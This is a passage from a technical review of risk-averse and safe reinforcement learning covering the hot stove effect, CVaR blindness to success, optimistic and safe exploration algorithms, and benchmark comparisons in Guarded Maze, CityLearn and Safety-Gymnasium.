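The simplest form of the problem involves no safety limit. Suppose a hazard zone has an activation probability of 0.1 and a severity of 10, so the average penalty per visit is 1, half the fixed penalty of 2 for a detour. The agent knows the detour's penalty but has to learn the zone's. It keeps entering the zone as long as the average penalty it has received there is no more than 2. If the hazard activates on any of the first four visits, this average rises above 2 and the agent switches to the detour for good. This happens to 34% of agents, and later runs of bad luck raise the share that eventually switch to 44%.

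Most agents underestimate the cost of the zone at first. After three visits, 73% have seen no charge and estimate the cost at zero. These agents keep visiting, so their estimates tend to rise towards the true value of 1. An agent that has left because its estimate was too high gets no more data, so it never corrects the estimate.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the *hot stove effect*. They showed that any process that repeats successful actions is biased against options that at first look worse than they are, and especially against risky and new ones. The name refers to a cat that sits on a hot stove lid and may never go near another, even a cold one.

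Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, describe both mistakes in people. When experimenters state the odds, most people prefer a certain loss of 3 to a 10% chance of losing 32. When people learn the odds by trying the options, most choose the gamble, as if the large loss were less likely than it is. Experience is even less informative about rarer harms. A doctor would have to give about 3,500 vaccinations to have an even chance of seeing a side effect that affects two children in 10,000. Experience can also make people more cautious. Young drivers took fewer risks for at least two months after a severe collision, but risky driving partly rebounded in the third. Unlike the cat, they kept driving, so they continued to experience safe trips.

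Denrell argues in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that an agent still has the bias if it only reduces its visits without stopping altogether. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that, under fairly general conditions, sample averages underestimate payoffs when earlier results influence which data a learner collects next. For costs, the equivalent error is an overestimate.

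Random trials don't necessarily solve the problem either. *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2022) studies a learner that usually picks the option with the best average so far and occasionally picks at random, with the random picks becoming rarer over time. One option always pays 0, and the other pays 1 or −1 with equal probability. Although both average zero, the probability that the learner picks the safe option approaches 1. The learner loses this preference if it gives more weight to payoffs from choices it was unlikely to make, or if it adds a bonus to the estimated value of options it has rarely tried.

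Slower learning also helps. Toyokawa and Gaissmaier (2022), in *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, consider a choice between a certain payoff of 1 and a risky one with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1. In the long run, a standard reinforcement learner prefers the worse, certain payoff if

learning rate × (inverse temperature + 1) > 2,

where the inverse temperature measures how strongly its choices follow its current estimates. With a learning rate of 0.5, the preference switches at an inverse temperature of 3. With a learning rate of 0.1, it switches only at 19. The drawback, as Denrell and March point out, is that a slower or less precise learner also stays longer with options that really are bad.

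### Blindness to success

Learning only from the worst episodes creates a different obstacle. The standard method for optimizing a policy's CVaR runs N episodes, keeps the fraction α with the lowest returns, and discards the rest. Each kept episode affects the policy in proportion to R − q, where R is its return and q is the highest return among the kept episodes. This difference is never positive, so the update can make the actions in bad episodes less likely, but it never directly reinforces the actions in good ones.

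Greenberg and colleagues call the result *blindness to success*. In their original Guarded Maze, which subtracts harm from the reward, they used batches of 400 episodes and α = 0.05, so the algorithm learned only from the worst 20 episodes in each batch. In these, the agent had usually met a guard or never reached the target. The agent took the long path in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but none of those episodes was ever among the worst 20. The episodes used for learning therefore provided no evidence that the long path was better than wandering around.

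In most training steps, the update was zero. An agent that reaches neither the guard nor the target always gets a return of −32. If all 20 of the worst episodes have this return, then q is also −32, every R − q is zero, and the policy doesn't change. The next batch comes from the same policy, so the same thing is likely to happen again. Any trip that reaches the target without meeting a guard returns at least −16, so a much better return is possible, but the algorithm can't detect this.

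Greenberg and colleagues define a *tail barrier* of width β as a distribution in which the worst fraction β of episodes all have the same return. They prove that if β is greater than α, the probability of escaping blindness within n training steps is at most

n × exp(−2N(β − α)²).

With a million steps, batches of 400, α = 0.05 and β = 0.25, the exponent is −32 and the bound is about 0.00000001. To escape, the learner would need a batch in which at most about 20 episodes had the lowest return, although the expected number is at least 100. Larger batches make this even less likely. The bound is useful only when the barrier is much wider than the tail. With β = 0.1, it exceeds 1 after eight steps and so rules nothing out, but in the maze the barrier was as wide as 0.9.

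### Becoming cautious gradually

CeSoR, the algorithm that Greenberg and colleagues propose, combines two changes. It begins with little aversion to risk, so that good episodes count, and it trains more often under dangerous conditions. For the maze, each training step works as follows:

1. Draw the conditions for 400 episodes. For 80 of them, the guard's presence and demand come from the real distribution. For the other 320, they come from an adjustable training distribution.
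2. Run the episodes, and give each of the 320 an importance-sampling weight to correct for the changed conditions. The algorithm limits all weights to between 0.2 and 5.
3. Shift the training distribution towards the conditions in the low-return episodes. This is the *cross-entropy method*. Here it sets the guard's probability and average demand to their weighted averages in those episodes.
4. Update the policy using the worst fraction α′ of episodes.

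The fraction α′ starts at 1, which includes every episode, and falls linearly to the target α over the first 80% of training. In the maze, which used 250 training steps, it was 0.525 at step 100 and reached 0.05 at step 200. The 80 episodes with real conditions keep the algorithm from overlooking dangers that become important only after the policy changes.

CeSoR learned the long path, but it needed both changes to do so. The agent learned the short path with gradual caution alone, and remained blind to success with dangerous conditions alone. Starting from an ordinarily trained policy that already reached the target didn't help either, because that policy took the short path.

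Greenberg and colleagues explain that the sampler keeps the agent sensitive to the danger from the guard while α′ is still large. This explanation is incomplete, because exact weights would cancel the extra danger on average, so the sampler would only reduce noise. The limits on the weights may help explain the effect, since they give heavily oversampled dangers more influence than their real probability warrants.

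CeSoR also did well in two other tasks. When following the erratic driver, with α = 0.01, it had a 28% lower tail cost than the other methods and avoided the rare accidents that the risk-neutral agent had. The standard CVaR method kept too far back and had a higher tail cost than the risk-neutral agent. In a task of assigning servers to user requests, the standard CVaR method ran eight servers all the time, while CeSoR normally ran five and added more when demand surged.

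As with any importance sampling, the designer needs control over the training conditions. This is usually possible in a simulator and sometimes outside one. For example, a company collecting driving data can send its cars out at more dangerous hours. The designer also has to choose which conditions the algorithm may vary, and the sampler can't make other sources of danger more common. Even a condition it can vary stops affecting returns when the agent no longer encounters it. This happened with the guard in the maze once CeSoR avoided the short path, and the sampler drifted back towards the real distribution. The drift was harmless because the agent had already learned the long path.

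*Return Capping* (2025) warns that gradual caution may leave the agent stuck with the policy that is best on average if the best cautious policy is very different from it. The maze result without the sampler is consistent with this.

### Using the good episodes

Other methods learn from successful episodes without controlling the hazard. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, start from the observation that an agent often needs to be cautious in only a few places. On an empty road, a careful driver and a risk-neutral one behave in much the same way. Their policy is therefore a mixture:

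π(a|s) = w(s)π′(a|s) + (1 − w(s))πⁿ(a|s).

Here πⁿ is a risk-neutral policy, π′ is an adjustable one, and w(s) is the probability of using π′ in state s. Training for CVaR changes π′ and w, while a separate algorithm can train πⁿ on all the recorded episodes, including the successful ones. Because πⁿ often takes the agent to the goal, the worst episodes are less likely to have identical returns, and the update is less likely to vanish.

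The researchers demonstrated this in a modified maze where each step subtracts 1 point and reaching the goal adds 10. A square on the shortest path adds a random amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 30. The long path avoids this square, but after the first move most of its actions match those of the risk-neutral policy, πⁿ. The trained agent mostly used π′ near the start and πⁿ further along. The researchers had calculated πⁿ beforehand and given it to the agent, so the test doesn't show that the agent could have found the route to the goal by itself. In the more complex tasks, the agent learned πⁿ during training.

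Luo and Delage (2026) note in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* that the mixture works mainly when cautious and risk-neutral actions agree in most states. It may therefore be better suited to finding a route around one dangerous square than to keeping a building's battery charged all month in case of a power cut.

*Return Capping* keeps every episode but counts any return above a cap as equal to the cap, which should be the α-quantile of the best cautious policy's returns. Suppose the long path always returns −4, while the short path returns 4 without a guard and −28 with one, and the guard is there 20% of the time. The short path has the higher average, at −2.4, but capping returns at −4 lowers it to −8.8 and makes the long path the better choice. An episode that never reaches the target still scores −32, so the learner can see that arriving is an improvement. However,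 the right cap depends on a policy the agent hasn't found yet.

Luo and Delage instead add a second way of calculating the same objective. The CVaR is the average of the quantiles in the tail, and a learner can estimate those quantiles step by step from all its data, much as a critic does. This second calculation lets good episodes influence the policy without changing the measure of risk. In tasks where the cautious behaviour was easy to identify, they report much better results than with the standard method.

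### Optimistic exploration

When harm is a separate cost with its own budget, an agent can also get stuck in behaviour that incurs no cost. In the constrained Guarded Maze, an agent that stays away from both paths satisfies any cost limit. McCarthy and colleagues observed this behaviour in WCSAC, the algorithm that uses a learned cost distribution to limit the CVaR. They suggest that WCSAC explored too little because it overestimated the cost of the long path. This resembles the hot stove effect, except that the mistaken estimate needn't come from a bad experience.

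Their algorithm, ORAC (Optimistic Risk-averse Actor-Critic), uses two policies. The *target policy* is the one that training improves and that the agent will eventually use. The *exploration policy* collects the data. It takes the target policy's average action and shifts it in the direction that most increases

optimistic reward − weight × optimistic tail cost.

ORAC trains several critics and treats their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. The optimistic reward is the critics' average prediction plus a multiple of their standard deviation (three times, in the maze). For cost, the algorithm averages each quantile across the critics, subtracts twice the standard deviation, and then averages the results over the tail of the cost distribution.

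Suppose two critics predict tail costs of 4 and 10 for the long path, which the agent has hardly tried. The average is 7, which is over the budget of 5. The standard deviation is 3, so the optimistic cost is 7 − 2 × 3 = 1, and the path looks worth trying. After enough trips, both critics should predict 4, which is still within the budget. For the short path, well-trained critics would both predict a tail cost of 20. Their predictions match, so the standard deviation is zero and the optimistic cost stays at 20. The method therefore lowers the estimate when the agent lacks experience, but not because the guard appears only some of the time.

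The weight starts from the Lagrange multiplier λ and changes with the estimated cost. An optimistic cost of 1 leaves 4 of the budget unused, which lowers the weight by 4, though never below zero. A cost of 20 exceeds the budget by 15, so the weight rises by 15. The permitted shift shrinks to zero during training, so the two policies end up the same.

McCarthy and colleagues ran each algorithm ten times at each guard probability, for 500,000 steps per run, with α = 0.05.

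| Algorithm | Found the long path, p = 0.15 | Average steps, p = 0.15 | Found the long path, p = 0.10 | Average steps, p = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORAC | 100% | 230,000 | 80% | 263,000 |
| WCSAC | 60% | 308,000 | 30% | 425,000 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0% | – | 0% | – |

SAC-Lagrangian, which limits only the mean cost, took the short path every time. This was the correct choice under that limit, because the short path's mean cost is within the budget at both probabilities.

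The evidence that ORAC is more reliable than WCSAC is fairly convincing but rests on few runs. If the two algorithms were equally reliable, a gap at least this large in ORAC's favour would occur by chance about 4% of the time at p = 0.15 and 3% at p = 0.10. The evidence that ORAC learns faster is weaker, because the averages count every failed run as 500,000 steps. When failed runs are excluded, WCSAC was faster at p = 0.15, averaging 180,000 steps to ORAC's 230,000, while ORAC was faster at p = 0.10, averaging about 204,000 steps to WCSAC's 250,000.

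In early experiments, the agents got stuck in the upper right corner and didn't explore the long path enough, so McCarthy and colleagues added the bonus of 1 there. Every algorithm received this bonus, so the comparison is fair, but the results don't show how often ORAC would find the long path without it.

### Exploring without causing harm

The main objection to optimism is that the agent may do harm while it finds out its optimism was wrong. ORAC is more likely to try a dangerous route if its critics disagree about it. McCarthy and colleagues acknowledge that ORAC aims for a safe final policy but does not guarantee safety during training.

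*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) keeps the optimism but limits the cost of acting on it. When the estimated cost is within the budget, its algorithm, COX-Q, explores by shifting the action in the direction of higher reward. When the estimate is over the budget, COX-Q looks for a direction that makes neither reward nor cost worse. It then shortens the shift if the full shift would take the predicted mean cost over the budget. For example, if the budget is 5, the current prediction is 4.4 and the full shift would add 1.2, COX-Q makes half the shift. It also adjusts the largest permitted shift according to the costs of recent trips.

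This protection depends on the cost critics, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't control the cost effectively when the critics' estimates are unreliable, especially early in training. Even with accurate estimates, COX-Q limits only the predicted mean cost, so the agent could still explore the short path at p = 0.15.

The alternative is to begin with a policy that is already safe. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) does this with an algorithm called SOOPER. The initial policy, or *prior*, may perform poorly as long as it keeps the expected cost within the budget. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the proposed action and then following the prior. If the total is below the budget, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise, the prior chooses the action. With a budget of 5, an agent that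 has accumulated a cost of 1 may take the proposed action if the pessimistic estimate is 3.5, but not if it is 4.5.

SOOPER does its riskier exploration in a learned model of the environment, where mistakes do no harm. The agent gets a bonus for visiting uncertain parts of the model. A simulated run ends when the prior would have to take over, and the agent then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the prior would earn from there. The agent therefore learns to avoid needing the prior when it can safely earn more without it. As real data make the model more accurate, the estimates become less pessimistic and the agent can try more actions.

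Under their assumptions, Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every training episode and the average reward approaches the best possible. They also tested SOOPER on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a target behind three tyres. Across five training runs, it earned about twice as much reward as the prior and stayed within the cost limit throughout.

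A safe prior removes the hardest part of the problem in the Guarded Maze, because an agent that starts with the long path doesn't have to discover it. That policy still has to come from recorded data or from a simulator where mistakes are harmless. The proof also assumes that the cost depends only on the state and action, and that the randomness is Gaussian noise in the agent's movements. A hidden guard who changes the cost of the same square from 2 to 20 doesn't fit this model. Even if it did, the guarantee would limit only the expected cost. Wendl and colleagues leave to future work any limits on the probability of reaching particular states.

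## What experiments show about the trade between safety and reward

In theory, caution can't raise the highest average reward an agent could earn. A safety limit only rules policies out, and an agent that maximises its worst-case return can at best match the average return of one that maximises the average. But experiments compare trained policies, and training often fails to find the best one. A measured difference in reward therefore combines the reward lost to caution with the effects of imperfect training, and several cautious agents have earned more than agents trained to ignore risk.

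The available tests also measure different things. The penalties that researchers add to recorded robot data are random, but they are part of the reward, so the agent has no cost budget to meet. Power cuts in CityLearn occur regardless of what the agent does, so they test preparation, not avoidance. The Safety-Gymnasium tasks have a separate cost and a budget, but every violation adds to the cost.

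### Random penalties in recorded robot data

An agent that learns only from recordings can't try actions that are absent from the data, so its critic has to estimate their value. Some estimates are far too high, and the policy then picks those actions. O-RAAC, the algorithm of Armengol Urpí and colleagues, limits this problem through imitation. One network proposes an action like those in the recordings, and another adjusts it slightly to raise the CVaR of the return. Without the imitation, the average return on one HalfCheetah dataset fell from 331 to −52.

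The cleanest test of risk aversion in that work is a comparison with O-D4PG, essentially the same algorithm trained to maximise the mean return. The medium datasets come from a partly trained robot and the expert datasets from a fully trained one. CVaR is the average return of the worst 10% of episodes, so higher is better.

| Data | Mean, O-RAAC | Mean, O-D4PG | CVaR, O-RAAC | CVaR, O-D4PG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
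| HalfCheetah, medium | 331 | 341 | 214 | 66 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 1,180 | 1,010 | 595 | 556 |
| Walker2d, medium | 1,282 | 308 | 751 | 31 |
| Walker2d, expert | 2,006 | 1,870 | 1,172 | 773 |
| Hopper, medium | 1,482 | 1,098 | 1,416 | 1,008 |
| Hopper, expert | 1,385 | 783 | 980 | 606 |

The expected trade appears only in the first row, where the risk-averse agent's mean was 3% lower and its CVaR was more than three times as high. In the other five rows, the risk-averse agent did better on both measures.

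Part of the reason is that Walker2d and Hopper episodes end when the robot falls. The hazard penalises leaning, so an agent that avoids it also stays upright for longer and collects more reward. On the medium Walker2d data, episodes lasted 397 steps on average with O-RAAC and 249 with O-D4PG. Longer episodes can't be the whole explanation, though, because BEAR, another risk-neutral method, lasted longer than O-RAAC on the expert Walker2d data and still earned less.

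Armengol Urpí and colleagues argue that risk aversion also protects the agent from errors in its critic's estimates when it strays from the recorded behaviour, because CVaR is pessimistic. On the expert Hopper data, O-D4PG leaned away from the hazard but went too far, into postures with too few recordings for reliable estimates. O-RAAC's gain in the mean is less consistent against BEAR, which had the higher mean on two of the six datasets, although O-RAAC had the higher CVaR on all six.

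### How CODAC treats unfamiliar actions

Ma and colleagues found that imitation doesn't always keep the estimates under control. On one set of Walker2d recordings, O-RAAC's critic predicted a return of about 770,000 where the measured return was 118. Their own algorithm, CODAC, lowers the estimates directly. In its basic form, each round of training reduces every quantile of an action's predicted return by

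(w/2) × (μ − β)/β,

where β is the frequency of the action in the data, μ is its frequency under a comparison policy that favours actions with high estimates, and w sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose w is 1 and the comparison policy chooses equally between two actions, one of which makes up 10% of the data and the other 90%. The estimate for the rare action falls by 2 per round, and the estimate for the common one rises by about 0.2.

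The shift is the same for every quantile, so it penalises an action for being unfamiliar, not for being risky. Risk aversion is introduced separately, by having the policy maximise CVaR. Ma and colleagues prove that if the penalty is positive for every action and large enough, then with high probability no estimated quantile is above the true one. The estimated mean and CVaR are then also no higher than their true values.

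The proof fits a probabilistic hazard poorly, because it assumes that every return in the possible range has at least some minimum probability density. A hazard with a fixed severity leaves a gap in that range. On the short path of the Guarded Maze, for example, the agent loses 2 or 20 in reward, but never 10. Other randomness may add some density in the gap, but only a little if the hazard is rare, and the proof requires a larger penalty as the density shrinks. The penalty is still valuable in practice. On ordinary HalfCheetah data without a hazard, removing the penalty cut the normalised score from 93.6 to 12.1.

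Ma and colleagues trained one version of CODAC to maximise the mean return and another to maximise CVaR, here the mean of the worst 10% of returns. In Risky PointMass, a point may cross a dangerous disc on its way to a goal. The CVaR version learned to avoid the disc completely, even though the training data came from a risk-neutral agent.

| Risky PointMass | Mean return | Median return | CVaR, worst 10% | Steps in the disc per 100 episodes |
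|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODAC for the mean | −8.60 | −4.05 | −51.96 | 108 |
| CODAC for CVaR | −6.05 | −4.89 | −14.73 | 0 |

The detour made a typical trip slightly worse, as the median shows, but improved the mean. At an average loss of 5 points per step, the first agent's 108 steps in the disc per 100 episodes lowered its mean by about 5.4 points per episode. Without those losses, its mean would have been about −3.2, so the detour avoided a loss of 5.4 points but reduced the reward by roughly 2.9. An agent that succeeded in maximising the mean would therefore have taken the detour too. Ma and colleagues suggest that another risk-neutral method may have crossed the disc because its training data lacked the rare losses that dominate the mean.

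In Risky Ant, the four-legged task, the CVaR version had a slightly worse mean (−456 instead of −433) but a better CVaR (−687 instead of −847), though the results varied widely between runs.

Results on the robots with random penalties were mixed. Across nine datasets, training for CVaR instead of the mean raised the CVaR on five and the mean on four. On three datasets it lowered both. The largest loss was on the medium Walker2d data, where the mean fell from 1,537 to 1,121 and the CVaR from 1,159 to 902. Ma and colleagues attribute such failures to the higher variance of CVaR estimates, which can make training unstable. The test is also noisy because, with ten test episodes per trained agent, the CVaR of the worst 10% is the return of a single episode.

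### Does the newer method do better?

Fukazawa and colleagues argue that O-RAAC's small adjustments to familiar actions can land in gaps between recorded behaviours. Their algorithm, RADAC, trains a diffusion model, which produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. A single training objective rewards both imitating the data and achieving a high CVaR. On the three medium-expert datasets, which mix recordings of medium and expert quality, about 1% of RADAC's actions were unlike those in the data, compared with 6% to 29% of O-RAAC's.

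In the main comparison, RADAC had the highest mean and the highest CVaR on all six datasets. An additional test used 1,000-step episodes and saved versions of each policy that were fixed in advance, so that no method could benefit from a lucky choice. In this test, at least one risk-neutral method had a higher CVaR than RADAC on four of the six datasets. None of these gaps is large compared with the uncertainty in the results, so the test doesn't show that RADAC is worse, but it does weaken the claim that RADAC is consistently better.

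Removing parts of the objective gave the most informative result. The reported figures are averages over three training runs on replay data, which record everything a robot did while it was learning.

| Training objective | HalfCheetah mean | HalfCheetah CVaR | Walker2d mean | Walker2d CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 486 | 270 | 617 | −96 |
| CVaR only | 3 | −28 | −14 | −53 |
| Both | 519 | 341 | 586 | 128 |

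On Walker2d, adding the conditional value at risk (CVaR) term to imitation lowered the mean return by 5% and raised the CVaR by 224 points. On HalfCheetah, it raised both. The CVaR term was useless without imitation, so most of the return came from staying close to the recorded behaviour.

Comparisons between algorithms are less reliable than comparisons within one algorithm. On replay data for Hopper, Ma and colleagues reported a mean of 1,551 for the CVaR version of CODAC, but Fukazawa and colleagues measured −48 when they ran CODAC themselves. For O-RAAC, the corresponding figures are 876 and −18. Both papers use the same penalty for leaning, so the gaps probably come from tuning, implementation or different versions of the data. The gaps are much larger than most of the differences that either paper attributes to risk aversion.

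### Power cuts that the agent cannot prevent

McCarthy and colleagues used CityLearn to simulate a building for a month, in 720 steps. The reward penalises the building's demand on the electricity grid, and the cost measures departures from a comfortable temperature. The cost budget of 720 allows an average departure of one degree per step. Charging a battery in case of a power cut may increase demand at other times.

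| Algorithm | Reward | Mean cost | CVaR, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | −606 | 773 | 861 |
| WCSAC | −1,418 | 623 | 700 |
| ORAC | −1,299 | 630 | 703 |

The two algorithms that limit CVaR kept it within the budget, but their penalty for grid demand was more than twice that of SAC-Lagrangian, which limits only the mean cost. SAC-Lagrangian exceeded even that limit by 53, so part of the difference in reward comes from meeting any limit at all rather than from protecting against rare events. The experiment doesn't show how large that part is.

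It is also unclear how much the risk measure contributed. Compared with SAC-Lagrangian, WCSAC lowered the CVaR by about 161 and the mean by about 149, while ORAC lowered them by about 158 and 143. Most of the improvement in the worst months came from lower costs across all months, and only 12 to 15 points came from a narrower gap between the worst months and the average. A stricter limit on the mean, at around 640, might have given nearly the same result, because outages affect about 10% of the steps, or around 72 a month, so good and bad luck partly cancel out. One severe outage every few years would be a harder test of risk aversion.

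During outages, the share of steps with an uncomfortable temperature was 0.73 for SAC-Lagrangian, 0.70 for WCSAC and 0.65 for ORAC. The share of energy demand that went unmet during outages was 0.61, 0.66 and 0.63, respectively. ORAC kept the temperature comfortable more often than the other two, but neither of the cautious algorithms, WCSAC and ORAC, met more of the building's demand than SAC-Lagrangian did. McCarthy and colleagues suggest that ORAC gave outages more weight relative to normal hours. ORAC also earned 118 more reward than WCSAC, although WCSAC's results varied by about as much between runs.

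### Worst-case costs in standard benchmarks

Tetteh and Fleming measured the tail of the cost distribution in Safety-Gymnasium, with 1,000-step episodes and a cost budget of 25. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes and averaged the ten highest episode costs, which gives the CVaR for the worst 10% of episodes. They called a policy tail-safe if this average was at most 25.

No standard algorithm was tail-safe in the first three navigation tasks. The CVaR of their costs ranged from 110 to 455, or 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget of 25. Most of the policies also exceeded the budget on average. In PointGoal1, where a robot drives to a goal among hazards, the three algorithms with the highest returns had mean costs of 47 to 52. Constrained policy optimisation stayed within the budget on average in that task, with a mean cost of 19, but its CVaR was 139 and its return was only 2.9, compared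 with about 25 for the best algorithms.

Tetteh and Fleming then tried stronger constraints of four kinds:

- A critic predicts whether the agent can still avoid a violation, and the agent pursues reward only where it can.
- The remaining budget becomes part of the state, as in Sauté RL.
- The Lagrange multiplier responds to the most expensive recent episodes instead of the mean.
- A quantile critic estimates the tail of the future cost for each action.

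None of them worked in PointGoal1. As the constraints tightened, the return fell towards zero while the CVaR stayed above about 130, so the agents lost reward without becoming tail-safe. Tetteh and Fleming also tried the last two kinds in PointButton1, where the agent has to press the correct button. The return stayed near zero there, and the CVaR stayed between 200 and 420.

The results were very different for robots that had to walk or run below a speed limit. The table compares SAC-Lagrangian with OQ-SAC, which Tetteh and Fleming adapted from ORAC. Both CVaR columns measure cost, so lower is better.

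| Task | Return, OQ-SAC | CVaR, OQ-SAC | Return, SAC-Lagrangian | CVaR, SAC-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 | 0 | 3,255 | 597 |
| Hopper | 877 | 1.0 | 1,164 | 97 |
| Ant | 2,656 | 0.9 | 2,909 | 6.1 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 | 10.7 | 1,273 | 6.8 |
| PointGoal2 | 4.6 | 358 | −0.2 | 475 |
| PointButton1 | 1.2 | 397 | −2.6 | 245 |
| CarButton1 | −0.7 | 468 | −0.3 | 331 |
| PointPush1 | −0.1 | 204 | 0.0 | 76 |

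OQ-SAC removed the tail on both robots, but its return was 12% lower on HalfCheetah and 25% lower on Hopper. A version that penalised only the mean cost was also tail-safe on both, so a special risk measure wasn't necessary. Training SAC-Lagrangian to a lower budget also made both robots tail-safe, in one run for each. HalfCheetah had a return of 1,693 with a budget of 10, and Hopper had a return of 1,000 with a budget of 5.

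### Why some tails are easier to control

Tetteh and Fleming suggest that an agent can control the tail without losing much reward only if it can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. On HalfCheetah, every test episode of one OQ-SAC policy stayed within the budget, with a median return of 2,931. In PointGoal2, the safe episodes earned almost no reward. In PointButton1, some safe episodes earned a high return, but only 7% of episodes were safe.

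This diagnosis is useful, but it comes close to restating the result, because a policy whose episodes are nearly all safe and rewarding usually has its tail costs under control already. Tetteh and Fleming present the pattern as an association, not as a necessary or sufficient condition, and they report an exception. In a version of PointGoal1 with two hazards, 94% of episodes stayed within the budget but the CVaR was 116, so the six unsafe episodes must have had an average cost of at least 177.

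That exception comes from an experiment that varied the number of hazards and kept everything else fixed. With one, four and eight hazards, the return stayed near 27 while the CVaR rose from 41 to 82 and then 177. With sixteen, the return fell to 7 and the CVaR reached 397. The two-hazard agent didn't fit the trend because its return was about zero. Each setting had only one training run, so the experiment can't establish that crowding causes the problem, and the policy wasn't tail-safe even with one hazard.

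The other evidence is also limited. Most results rest on three training runs, and each CVaR is estimated from ten episodes per run. The study of stronger constraints uses a single archive of 38 runs, one for each configuration. The comparison between walking and navigation can't separate the effect of the robot's task from the effect of the type of cost. Every task with a controllable tail had a speed limit, which a robot can obey anywhere by slowing down, while every task without a controllable tail had hazards along the way to the goal.

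### A more favourable result on the same task

McCarthy and colleagues had much more success in PointGoal1, where ORAC earned a reward of 34.2, only 3% less than SAC-Lagrangian's 35.1. ORAC also lowered the average cost of the worst half of episodes from 25.4 to 8.9, within the limit of 10. As in CityLearn, SAC-Lagrangian exceeded its limit on mean cost, which was 15.5.

The two studies set equally strict limits, since a budget of 10 over 400 steps permits the same share of unsafe steps as 25 over 1,000. But McCarthy and colleagues made each simulated step longer, so a robot may cross a hazard in fewer steps and incur less cost. They also trained for 5 million steps instead of 1 million, and measured milder tails: the worst half and the worst quarter of episodes.

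The milder tails don't explain the whole difference. When ORAC trained on the worst quarter of episodes, those episodes had an average cost of 10.0. The worst tenth can't have averaged more than 25, because at 25 it would account for the entire cost of the worst quarter. That is at most 2.5 times the budget, well below the 4.4 times or more that Tetteh and Fleming found for standard algorithms. The longer steps and training therefore probably matter, but neither study tested them separately.

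In PointButton1, which has moving obstacles, caution reduced reward more. ORAC trained on the worst quarter earned 11.2, 23% less than SAC-Lagrangian's 14.6, and WCSAC earned 10.1, 31% less. Even under these easier conditions, both methods exceeded the budget, with CVaRs of 12.7 and 11.4 respectively.

### Testing uncertain activation directly

In all these Safety-Gymnasium tasks, the agent's state, its action and the next state fully determine the cost of a step. Tetteh and Fleming also tested their policies without random actions, so chance enters mainly through the starting conditions and, in navigation, through a new layout for each episode. The robot can sense that layout, so a more skilful robot could find a way through a difficult one. In the highest-cost navigation episodes, costs accumulated over long stretches, which looks more like a robot in trouble than bad luck. With a hidden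 hazard, however, better driving doesn't reveal which trip is dangerous. The benchmarks therefore show that a limit on the mean cost can leave a long tail of high-cost episodes, but they provide little evidence about how a learner responds to the activation probability p.

Some environments come closer to isolating the effect of chance. McCarthy and colleagues used two guard probabilities in the Guarded Maze but kept the guard's demand fixed, so the lower probability also reduced the mean cost of the short path. The stochastic maze of Lu, Sinha and Varakantham does this better, but it has no rare, severe hazards.

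A direct test could take a standard navigation task and replace the certain cost of 1 per unsafe step with a cost of 1/p, charged with probability p. Every fixed policy would have the same mean cost at p = 1, 0.1 and 0.01. If the hazard is hidden and drawn independently at each step, the best policy under a limit on mean cost also stays the same, so any change in a learner's behaviour would reflect the difficulty of learning from rare costs. Learners that limit the CVaR should become more cautious as p falls. Repeating the test with one draw per episode, and with a visible warning, would show whether agents use what they learn about the hazard.

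At p = 0.01 per episode, an evaluation of 100 episodes could easily contain no active hazard. But the tester knows p and, if the agent can't react to the hazard, can calculate its costs exactly from the time it spends in the zone. If such an agent spends 20 steps there in every episode and the hazard is drawn once per episode, its total cost is 2,000 in 1% of episodes and zero in the rest. The mean is 20, within the usual budget of 25, but the CVaR of the worst 5% is 400.
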